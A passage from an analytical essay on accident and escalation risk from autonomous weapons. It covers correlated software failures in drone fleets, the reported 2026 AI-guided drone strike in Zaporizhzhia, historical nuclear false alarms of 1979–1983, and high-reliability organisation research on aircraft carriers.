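Comparing single weapons makes the autonomous drone look somewhat worse than it should, because it carries four missiles and a Harpy is one munition. On the same assumptions, four Harpies would make about 1.6 wrongful attacks. Their operators could stop after the first bad result if they launched them one at a time, but not if they launched all four together. So Scharre is right that autonomy raises damage potential if everything else is equal, although ammunition and endurance can matter as much. A semi-autonomous drone with a careless controller can hit several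 wrong targets, more than the one a Harpy can hit.

A pilot who fires a HARM also knows which radar it is aimed at, and can take into account a hospital next to it. A Harpy's operators don't know which radar it will find, so they can consider only the general risk of attacking radars in the region.

### Copies that fail together

Armed forces buy weapons by the hundred or the thousand, so Scharre argues that they should also consider the total damage that all the weapons of one type operating at the same time could do. The chance that they fail together depends partly on the kind of fault.

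After the Lohatla accident, the board of inquiry found sheared pins in ten of the South African army's 48 guns of that type. A pin had also failed in a similar gun in another country, and according to Semono, Lekota complained that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The guns shared a weakness, but mechanical parts wear and break at different times, so one gun failed and the army took the others out of service.

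Software offers less of this protection. Identical programs normally give the same output for the same input, so if one drone mistakes a snow-covered bus for a missile launcher, every copy will make that mistake about the same image. When it snows, the copies could all fail at once. A faulty update can reach the whole fleet overnight, and an enemy who learns to trick one drone can trick the rest the same way.

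Suppose a fleet has 1,000 drones with four munitions each, and a drone that fails fires all four at wrong targets. If each drone independently has a 0.1% chance of failing during an operation, one drone fails on average, so the expected number of wrongful shots is four. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that a shared flaw makes all the drones fail, the expected number is still four, since 0.1% of 4,000 is four.

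| Wrongful shots in one operation | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 36 | 63% | 0 |
| 40 or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 (all 4,000 shots) |

The two fleets have the same average, but only the one with the shared flaw has a realistic chance of killing on the scale of a battle. It will also usually have the better record. After 100 operations, there is about a 90% chance that it has never fired a wrongful shot, while the other fleet will have fired about 400. A general who compared their records would therefore very likely choose the more dangerous fleet.

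The 4,000 figure is a worst case. If snow triggers the flaw and only 200 of the drones are over snow, the limit is 800 shots. The drones also have to find enough wrong targets, and commanders who hear about the first attacks in time can ground the rest. Shared software also has the advantage that engineers can correct every copy with one update, but only if they discover the flaw in a small test or a small accident.

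### Do people make more varied mistakes?

Scharre argues that human diversity protects armies against mass failure. Because people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, he considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers will make exactly the same mistake. He offers no data for this, and the argument is only partly convincing.

Human decisions may vary more than the outputs of identical programs, but they are not independent, because people share training, orders and equipment. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment never discussed their work, but many still made the same errors. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, two Patriot batteries misidentified the same aircraft within seconds.

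Diversity among human operators also limits the damage less than one might expect when they approve targets that one program suggests. Suppose the fleet's shared flaw produces 4,000 wrong recommendations, and each drone has its own operator. If the operators decide independently and each approves 90% of the wrong targets, they will almost certainly approve between 3,500 and 3,700 in total. Their independence makes the total more predictable, but reducing it requires better judgment. If they are careful and approve only 10%, the total falls to about 400.

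The stronger argument for involving many people is that one of them may raise the alarm. If each of the 1,000 operators has only a 1% chance of recognising and reporting the flaw, the chance that at least one will is more than 99.99%. That is a great advantage over 1,000 identical programs, all of which would miss the flaw. A report saves lives only if it reaches the other operators in time and they believe it, so the benefit depends on communications and on how officers treat a soldier who thinks the system is wrong.

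### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that the drone had chosen its exact target without a human pilot.

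Ukrainian experts and officials told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that it navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. They said that near the station, its software picked out an object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Other drones in the war already used AI in the last stage of an attack, but only after a remote pilot had selected the target.

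The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the group of about six that attacked that day transmitted no radio signals. This suggests that nobody was piloting them, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Stronger evidence comes from an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, that investigators found inside. Its contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read both the terrain images and the code that listed what the drone had learned to attack. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei* reports that the list covered a range of targets, including petrol stations.

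Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Reporters photographed the computers from two similar drones, and Nvidia identified the computers from the pictures. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Outlook India (2026) notes that the assessment comes from the Ukrainian side and that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The account seems credible, but the claim about how this drone selected its target rests mainly on what Ukrainian investigators said they read in its computer.

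Even if the account is entirely correct, the drone seems to have killed people by missing its intended target. This differs from a targeting error, in which a weapon attacks the wrong thing, such as a school bus that its software has labelled as an army lorry. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* adds that it hit the wall of an apartment building, close to people who were sheltering there. More accurate target recognition would probably not have saved them. Better steering might have brought the drone to the propane tanks, and the explosion could have killed more people.

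The drone's operators had also deliberately sent it to a petrol station. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these test drones at civilian objects, such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. The attack was deliberate and only the place of the explosion could have been accidental, so the strike is not evidence that an autonomous weapon escaped its operators' intentions.

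People chose the petrol station and the software chose which tank to strike, so whether the drone was fully autonomous depends on which of these counts as the target. Either way, the drone had much less freedom than a Harpy searching a region for hours. Each drone could explode only once, so the group could cause about six explosions. But the computer costs only a few hundred dollars, so cost alone would hardly stop an army from launching thousands of such drones with the same software.

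### An earlier test in Ukraine

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", although he classed the Harpy as one. That statement is now out of date, given the Zaporizhzhia drones and a reported earlier Ukrainian test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 with no human involved in the final decision. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim.

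Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) adds details from Kokhanovskyy's interview with New Scientist. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front line in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they searched for and attacked targets. Nobody could see what they saw or communicate with them. Kokhanovskyy said everything they found in the area would be destroyed. The military unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the results, and he said the attack had hit several soldiers and a lorry. He had supplied the technology but had not taken part in the test.

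If this is true, nobody could correct a failure until the attack was over, and the inspection might not have revealed one either. There was no recording of the attacks, so the unit inferred the hits from the bodies and the wrecked lorry. If a drone had flown off and killed a farmer outside the inspected area, the unit might not have noticed. Small Wars Journal says more generally that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check what happened.

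According to Lrytas, a 2021 United Nations report claimed that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, might have attacked people autonomously earlier, in 2020, but the report gave no specific data. The date of the first autonomous attack on people is therefore uncertain, and autonomous weapons may have killed people before the first documented civilian deaths.

### Why armies want weapons without a radio link

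Such weapons are attractive mainly because jamming a radio link doesn't affect a drone that doesn't use one. Hindustan Times reports that Russian and Ukrainian forces jam signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. A radio link can also reveal where the operator is, and Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets. Autonomous weapons can also react to an attack faster because they don't have to wait for a person, and an army could launch many drones at once without a pilot for each.

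Fear of falling behind adds to the pressure. In an interview reprinted in Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, argued that Russia would build fully autonomous drones without communication links. He wanted Ukraine to build them first and regulate them afterwards, because it was fighting for survival. A government in that position may well see the risk of an accident as small compared with the risk of losing the war.

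A drone can resist jamming without choosing its own target. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so a pilot can see the target and break off the attack without using radio. Both also use software that steers the drone for the last seconds after an operator has picked a target, even if jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still made the decision to use it. These methods provide much of the benefit of letting the machine choose, with a far smaller search area.

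They work less well if nobody knows where the target is. A petrol station stays where it is, so operators can choose it beforehand, but a mobile missile launcher behind enemy lines may have moved by the time a drone arrives. The military case for letting the weapon search is strongest for mobile targets, but the potential for damage is also high, because the drone needs time and a wide area to search, and its operators can't see what else is in that area.

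Some experts told Kramer that weapons with AI could be safer than ordinary bombs and shells, which can't detect what they are about to hit. This seems right for a weapon that checks a fixed aiming point and aborts if it sees a bus there, but it is less clear for a weapon that searches for its targets. A shell usually lands near the place its crew aimed at, whereas a drone that mistakes buses for launchers can hit a bus anywhere in its search area.

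In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI laboratories to permit all lawful uses of their models, and Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons, according to Hindustan Times. Such a refusal can keep one company's models out of a weapon, but it would not have affected the drones in Zaporizhzhia, because software that recognises only a few kinds of object can run on a consumer computer that sells for as little as $249.

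## From a weapons accident to a catastrophe

If a fleet of 1,000 drones fired all 4,000 of its munitions at wrong targets, and each shot killed three people, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia did, 12,000 people would die. That would be terrible, but much less deadly than a major war. An accident could do far more harm if the failing weapons were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by themselves, or if a government mistook a smaller accident for an attack and retaliated.

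### Accidents that are vast in themselves

The planet killer can cause a catastrophe without anyone misjudging anything. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) asked whether real autonomous weapons could do the same. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions, within minutes to several years. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it in the near term because of their cost and limits on production.

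The drone example supports this view. At three deaths per munition, a million deaths would take about 333,000 munitions, or 83 fleets of 1,000 drones in which every drone failed completely and hit people. Cheap computers have weakened the argument from cost. But an army with that many drones would be very unlikely to have them all armed and in the air at once, and somebody would probably ground the rest after the first few thousand deaths.

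One large nuclear weapon could kill a million people if it exploded over a big city. The switches and signals inside modern warheads make an accidental explosion very unlikely, but they don't stop a vehicle from carrying a warhead to the wrong place. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) worried that countries might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or torpedoes, which an enemy could hack or which could slip out of control. A nuclear-armed drone that strayed towards a rival's coast might look like the start of an attack, even if its warhead never went off.

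That kind of misunderstanding seems to be the larger danger. Maas and colleagues concluded that combining AI with nuclear weapons had a much higher potential for global catastrophe than autonomous weapons, and described six hypothetical scenarios in which the combination could make nuclear escalation more likely.

### How a small accident could start a war

Suppose a naval drone mistakes a rival's patrol boat for a legitimate target and sinks it. Horowitz and colleagues would call this accidental escalation, because the drone's owners escalated without intending to. They distinguish it from inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts on purpose but doesn't realise it is crossing a line its opponent cares about. Accidental escalation can lead to inadvertent escalation. The rival might sink a ship in reply, thinking this a measured response, without knowing that the ship was guarding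 a submarine armed with nuclear missiles.

Whether the first sinking leads to war depends largely on four conditions.

The event has to be ambiguous. If the drone had also attacked two ships on its own side, the rival would have good reason to think it had malfunctioned.

Existing tensions also matter. In a calm year the rival would probably demand an explanation, but during a blockade it might see the sinking as the first shot of a war it already expected.

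For a weapons accident to become a catastrophe, the rival must feel that it has little time to respond. A government can wait a week for an inquiry if its forces would survive an attack, but not if it fears losing its missiles within the hour.

Finally, the drone's owners must be unable to convince the rival that the attack was an accident. Saying so proves little, because a government that had attacked on purpose might say the same. Grounding the whole drone fleet or handing over the drone's recordings would be more convincing, because an attacker would be reluctant to do either. But some autonomous drones may not keep recordings.

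A war can start when one of these conditions is missing, but only if the others are worse. A government with plenty of time can still panic, and one with a trusted hotline may not use it.

False alarms of missile attacks are the best-documented tests of how people behave in such a situation. No weapon fired in the cases below, and most of the people involved were duty officers, not heads of government. But like the rival in the example, they faced what looked like an attack and had minutes to find out whether it was one.

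### How the American warning system worked

In 1980 the Senate's armed services committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate a series of American false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that the system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch and ground radars to detect the missile itself some minutes later. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical phenomena, something that fooled the satellites was unlikely to fool the radars too.

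The information went to four command posts. The most important for these cases were NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; and a command centre at the Pentagon. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results.

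If something looked odd, the command posts held a "missile display conference" of duty officers. If the NORAD commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, but nobody had convened one as of October 1980.

Four threat assessment conferences took place between January 1979 and June 1980. Two of them concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon generated a report of a missile launch after picking up a piece of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and at first it seemed that one might land in the United States.

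The October alarm shows how little time there could be. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom later told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

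The other two conferences resulted from faults inside the warning system. On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays indicated a massive Soviet attack. Wright writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that the attack had the features of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at other command posts, which made a local glitch seem unlikely, but those posts were all receiving the data from NORAD and so could not independently confirm it.

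The attack was a simulation generated by software for testing NORAD's new computers, and it had somehow moved to the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. The exact cause remains unknown. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators had failed to reproduce the fault in four months, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

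The direct links to the sensors exposed the error. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, includes defence secretary Harold Brown's account to Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the contradiction within 60 seconds. The conference rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, but it counts from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

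Sources disagree about how far American forces reacted. Ten fighters took off to defend against bombers. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without him on board. Kimball (2019) writes that the bomber and missile forces "went on full alert", but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no American nuclear force had gone to a higher state of alert. Brown's account seems more reliable, since he wrote it within two weeks and for the president, who most needed to know, but he had an interest in making the system look sound.

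On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about it at the time. Hard-liners in Carter's administration shaped the reply, which called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". The Soviets answered that the reply was not satisfactory.

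The two governments already had a 1976 agreement on sending each other urgent messages about nuclear incidents, called NUCFLASH messages, but they had little trust in each other. This exchange took place days after the danger had passed. An explanation in the same tone during the six minutes of the alarm might have done more harm than good.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still followed his instructions and sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

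Hart and Goldwater explain the cause. NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some zeros with 2s, so "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD staff couldn't see what their own equipment was sending.

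The design of the message was arguably a worse fault than the chip, which became famous because it cost 46 cents. One wrong digit turned a line check into a warning of nuclear war, whereas in a sensible design it would only have made the check unreadable. NORAD later changed the message so that it no longer mentioned missiles.

The command posts realised within minutes that the warning was false, for three reasons:

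- The sensors that reported to them directly had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not change in the way they would during a real attack.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The response to the alarm nevertheless went further than necessary. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically led the crew of an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. As with the Patriot launchers on standby, somebody's precaution set off an action he hadn't asked for.

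Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again.

After the first alarm, the command posts opened a secure telephone line so that people could overrule a false computer warning, according to a White House fact sheet sent by Brzezinski (1980). SAC also told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. This check probably reduced false alarms, but it would probably also have slowed the bombers' escape slightly in a real attack.

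A well-known story about Brzezinski may be about this alarm rather than the one in November. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at about the right time of night, and a chip that wrote 2s instead of zeros could have produced the figure 2,200, though not 250.

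If the story is broadly accurate, the check barely came in time. According to Gates, Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The conference in November had taken nearly six minutes to reject the warning.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a much worse moment. Two years earlier, the KGB had made it a main objective not to miss any preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a secret speech by its then chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). Some Soviet leaders feared that the West would use a NATO exercise in the autumn of 1983 as cover for a first strike. The United States was also openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe in response to similar Soviet ones, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

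A little after midnight, a satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off cloud tops, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. Stanislav Petrov, the officer commanding the warning bunker, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

Besides the small number of missiles, Physics Today gives two reasons for Petrov's doubts. He didn't fully trust the satellites, and the ground radars had detected nothing. But the radars would have needed several more minutes to detect real missiles, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence when he first had to decide. Unlike the American officers in 1979, he had to reject a warning from the sensors themselves before a second kind of sensor could confirm or refute it.

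Petrov's task was to assess the warning and report it, and people above him would still have had to decide what to do. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore exaggerates his role when it states that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching missiles in retaliation. If he had reported the warning as real, his superiors might have noticed that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, or waited for the radars. They might also have believed him, since they were already expecting an attack.

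The three alarms passed some checks and failed others:

| Alarm | Did the sensors report an attack? | Did the attack look realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | No | Yes |
| June 1980 | No | No |
| September 1983 | Satellites did, radars did not | No, too few missiles |

None of the alarms passed both checks. Asking whether the attack made sense would not have helped officers reject the November alarm, which came from a simulation designed to be plausible. In 1983, Petrov could not have used satellite data to reject the alarm because the satellites had produced it. Checks of very different kinds are therefore useful. A satellite fault that imitated hundreds of launches in a plausible pattern would have been much harder to reject, at least until the radars had time to detect any real missiles.

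### Luck or good safeguards?

People who agree on these facts draw opposite conclusions. Brown wrote that the November alarm was on the whole reassuring, because the system had corrected the error before it could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater thought the human part of the system had worked in June even though the electronic part had failed. They denied that the United States had come close to starting a nuclear war, because senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left on an attack. Horowitz and colleagues note that there is no known case of an accidental war, and that accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation.

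Others find the same record alarming. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) stated that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was disturbed in 1979 by what he called complacency about false alerts. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan regarded these alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, which might have ended worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time or a political crisis had made officers jumpier. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape kept officials from seeing deeper problems in the system's design.

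The disagreement is partly about what counts as a test of the safeguards. The Senate report gives the number of conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, none of which led to a mistaken attack. For each count, the table shows the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence, assuming the events were independent and equally dangerous.

| Events | Number | Highest plausible chance that one such event leads to a mistaken attack |
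|---|---|---|
| All missile display conferences on routine matters | 3,703 | 0.08% |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 147 | 2% |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53% |

If every odd detection counts as a test of the whole system, there have been thousands of successes, but if only convincing alarms count, there have been four, which is hardly any evidence. Counting only convincing alarms seems better for judging how leaders would react to one, since most of the routine conferences never gave anyone a reason to consider retaliating. But the larger count also includes the work of duty officers, whose skill at rejecting other alarms is part of the reason convincing ones are rare.

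The more important gap is that none of the four conferences took place during a direct military confrontation. A warning system that works in a calm year may still fail in a crisis, much as the F-22's software fault appeared only when the aircraft crossed the date line. There is some evidence from tense periods, including false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of them involving NORAD, and Petrov's alarm, which came in a very tense year. No war followed, but a handful of cases can't exclude a fairly high risk.

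Leaders might well be more careful in a crisis because they would know that people were tense, but a warning that seems absurd on a quiet night is more believable when an enemy has spent the week threatening to attack. Suppose an officer thinks there is a one in a million chance of an attack on a given night, and that a convincing warning is 1,000 times more likely if an attack is under way than if it isn't. The warning should raise his estimate to about one in 1,000. If he had started at one in 100, the same warning should raise it to about 91%. So a reasonable officer could reject the warning in the first case and believe it in the second, even though the equipment was equally reliable.

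Repairs don't guarantee an end to false alarms either. In November 1979 Brown told Carter that new rules had eliminated the chance of another such incident. NORAD also spent $16 million to move its testing to a separate site. These steps dealt with test data, but the next false alarms came from the chip. By June 1980 Brown was warning that some unrelated malfunction might cause another alert, though he insisted that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action. About four years after the false warnings, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were continuing despite the corrections.

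The safeguards also depend on how leaders plan to respond to a warning. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, argued that the safeguards became weaker in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way. A false alarm is more dangerous under such a plan than under a plan to wait for explosions, because the checks have to work within minutes.

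Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite worry by asking whether officers who had just dismissed a stream of false data could have recognised a real attack that followed it. A country can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence before it reacts, but this might give an enemy a better chance of destroying the country's forces on the ground.

### When two automatic systems react to each other

In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials what would happen if Soviet officers detected an American alert caused by a false alarm. The Soviets might alert their own forces, and the Americans might take that as confirmation of the original warning. An unnamed official could not rule out such a chain reaction. He said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

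People would have made most of the decisions in that chain, so they would have had some chance to break it. The stock market "flash crash" of May 2010 suggests that a similar chain between machines might run much faster. According to official investigators, a program selling a large order set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. Fast trading programs bought what it sold and then quickly resold much of it to one another. This increased the volume, so the first program sold even faster.

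The causes of the crash are disputed, so it works better as an example of how programs could drive one another's actions than as proof that they did.

In a simple model of what the military version might look like, two navies have automatic weapons in range of each other. One side's weapons answer each incoming shot with an average of *a* shots, and the other side's answer with an average of *b*. After one accidental shot, each round of fire and return fire has, on average, *a* × *b* times as many shots as the round before.

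If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.5, the multiplier is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. If *b* is 3, the multiplier is 1.5, and after ten rounds the side that fired the accidental shot is firing about 58 shots at a time. If each round takes 12 seconds, ten rounds take two minutes, and most people on both ships will still be trying to find out what happened.

The first navy built fairly restrained weapons in both cases, but it couldn't know whether they were safe, because the outcome also depended on *b*. This dependence is the strongest part of the analogy. Programs on a stock exchange also interact with competing programs whose rules their owners don't know, and each may work exactly as its owners intend and still contribute to a market outcome that nobody wants.

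A war differs from a stock market in other ways. Trading programs from different firms interact all day, whereas opposing weapons are usually out of range of each other, and their commanders can keep them switched off. Falling share prices tend to attract buyers looking for cheap shares, which helps the market recover, but losses in a war give the injured side another reason to fight. An exchange can also cancel a mistaken trade afterwards, while the loss of a ship is permanent.

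The biggest difference is that financial exchanges have circuit breakers and a regulator. In 2010, prices recovered after trading in one important futures market paused for five seconds. Two navies could agree on a similar pause, but while they were firing on each other neither could be sure the other would keep to it, and the side that stopped first might lose a ship.

For a violent exchange between ships to become a nuclear war, heads of government would still have to decide to use nuclear weapons, unless they had delegated or automated that decision. But by the time they learned of the exchange, it might already have killed hundreds of people and destroyed sensors they needed to understand it. Horowitz and colleagues also see a less direct danger. If one country's autonomous weapons seem able to find and destroy another's nuclear forces, the weaker country may rely more on nuclear weapons,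 or automate more of its own response, to avoid losing them. An accident would then be more dangerous for that country.

They also argue that automation could reduce the risk if governments used it well. Software that compared the satellite and radar data could have exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 in seconds instead of minutes, giving leaders more time. The effect of automation on the risk of accidental war therefore depends on whether governments use the extra time to think or simply fire sooner.

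### Putting a number on the risk

A small yearly risk can become large over a lifetime. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 0.5% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%.

The 0.5% figure is very hard to justify. One way to estimate the yearly risk is to multiply the number of serious false alarms per year by the share of time that nuclear powers spend in a severe crisis, and then by the chance that a false alarm during a crisis would lead leaders to launch missiles. This ignores alarms in calm periods, on the assumption that officers would reject them.

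The four threat assessment conferences in 18 months suggest about 2.7 serious alarms a year for that period. The rate may have been lower afterwards, since Blair reported that warning failures continued but did not trigger alert measures. The other two inputs are little more than guesses:

| | Serious alarms per year | Time in severe crisis | Chance of a launch | Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years |
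|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 3.3 million | 0.0015% |
| Pessimistic | 2.5 | 2% | 10% | 0.5% | 22% |
| Very pessimistic | 3 | 5% | 20% | 3% | 78% |

The highest estimate is 100,000 times the lowest, although none of the inputs is obviously absurd. Reporting only the middle row would make the risk look much better known than it is. The chance that leaders would launch is the most influential input, and it also has the least evidence behind it.

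The historical record casts doubt only on the highest estimate of the yearly risk. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the yearly risk had been 3% throughout, as in the very pessimistic estimate, the chance of getting through 77 years without an accidental nuclear war would have been about 10%. Under the pessimistic estimate of 0.5% it would have been 68%, and under the optimistic estimate almost 100%. The absence of such a war is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the optimistic estimate as under the pessimistic one, which is weak evidence for choosing between them. The comparison is also slightly biased, because fewer people would be alive to make it if such a war had happened.

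The risk probably also varies from year to year. Suppose 49 out of 50 years are calm, with a risk of 0.01% each, and one contains a severe crisis with a risk of 20%. The total risk over the 50 years is about 20%, nearly the same as with a steady 0.5% a year. But almost all of the danger falls in the crisis year, and officers could spend decades correctly rejecting false alarms without learning much about how they would behave during a crisis.

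## Whether organisation, engineering and rules can contain the risk

Some organisations run dangerous equipment for decades with remarkably few disasters. If armed forces could do the same with complex weapons, the pessimistic estimates of the risk would be too high, and accidents that are inevitable in theory might almost never happen.

### What researchers observed on aircraft carriers

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California at Berkeley, went to sea on American aircraft carriers to find out why the ships didn't have more accidents. A carrier's flight deck seems to have everything Perrow warned about. Jets land about once a minute on a short, moving runway, close to fuel, bombs and other aircraft with their engines running. Many of the people working around them are barely out of school, and nearly all of the crew move on to other jobs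 within a few years.

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), the three researchers credited the good record to a set of habits:

- Training never stops. Because somebody is always new, somebody else is always teaching, and this keeps the old hands from getting careless.
- Many people follow each landing over several channels at once. They know what a normal landing sounds like, so they notice when something is missing.
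- Authority moves around. Rank decides in quiet periods, but when the deck is busy, people defer to whoever knows most about the problem.
- Anyone can stop flying. Even the most junior sailor has a duty to halt operations if he sees a danger, and nobody punishes him if he turns out to be wrong.

Landau and Chisholm (1995) give an example of the last habit. A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the next day it held a ceremony to commend him.

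This is high-reliability theory at its best, and it offers an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central control and local discretion, which is to teach everyone the same drill and let anyone interrupt it. This works partly because stopping does little harm on a carrier, where a pilot who can't land can usually circle, refuel from a tanker aircraft or fly ashore. A Patriot crew facing a possible missile has no comparable way to delay its decision.

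*Machine Failing* points out that in many of the military operations in these studies, such as flying outside combat, safety was protected from competing goals. Carriers have been less safe in war. On 29 July 1967 the USS Forrestal was preparing an air strike on North Vietnam when a surge of electricity fired a rocket from a parked fighter. The rocket hit another aircraft's fuel tank, bombs exploded in the fire, and 134 men died. The launch should have been prevented by a safety pin and by a firing cable that was meant to stay unplugged until the aircraft reached the catapult. The Navy's investigation found that crews had been plugging in the cable early to save time, and the pin was not in place either.

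The Navy improved its firefighting and weapons handling after the disaster, so carrier crews in the 1980s could draw on its lessons. This supports the claim that organisations can learn. It also shows that they may learn only after a disaster, and that a good safety routine can weaken when war makes speed more valuable.

The habits also need people who can see what is happening. A drone with no radio link has nobody around it who could notice the equivalent of a lost tool. Its owners can still train carefully and inspect it before launch, but after launch nobody can call a halt.

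### Sagan's test on American nuclear forces

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to compare Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory. He regarded this as a tough test for Perrow's theory because the conditions strongly favoured high-reliability theory. Nobody had set off a nuclear weapon by accident, leaders had every reason to put safety first, and the forces had money, discipline and constant training.

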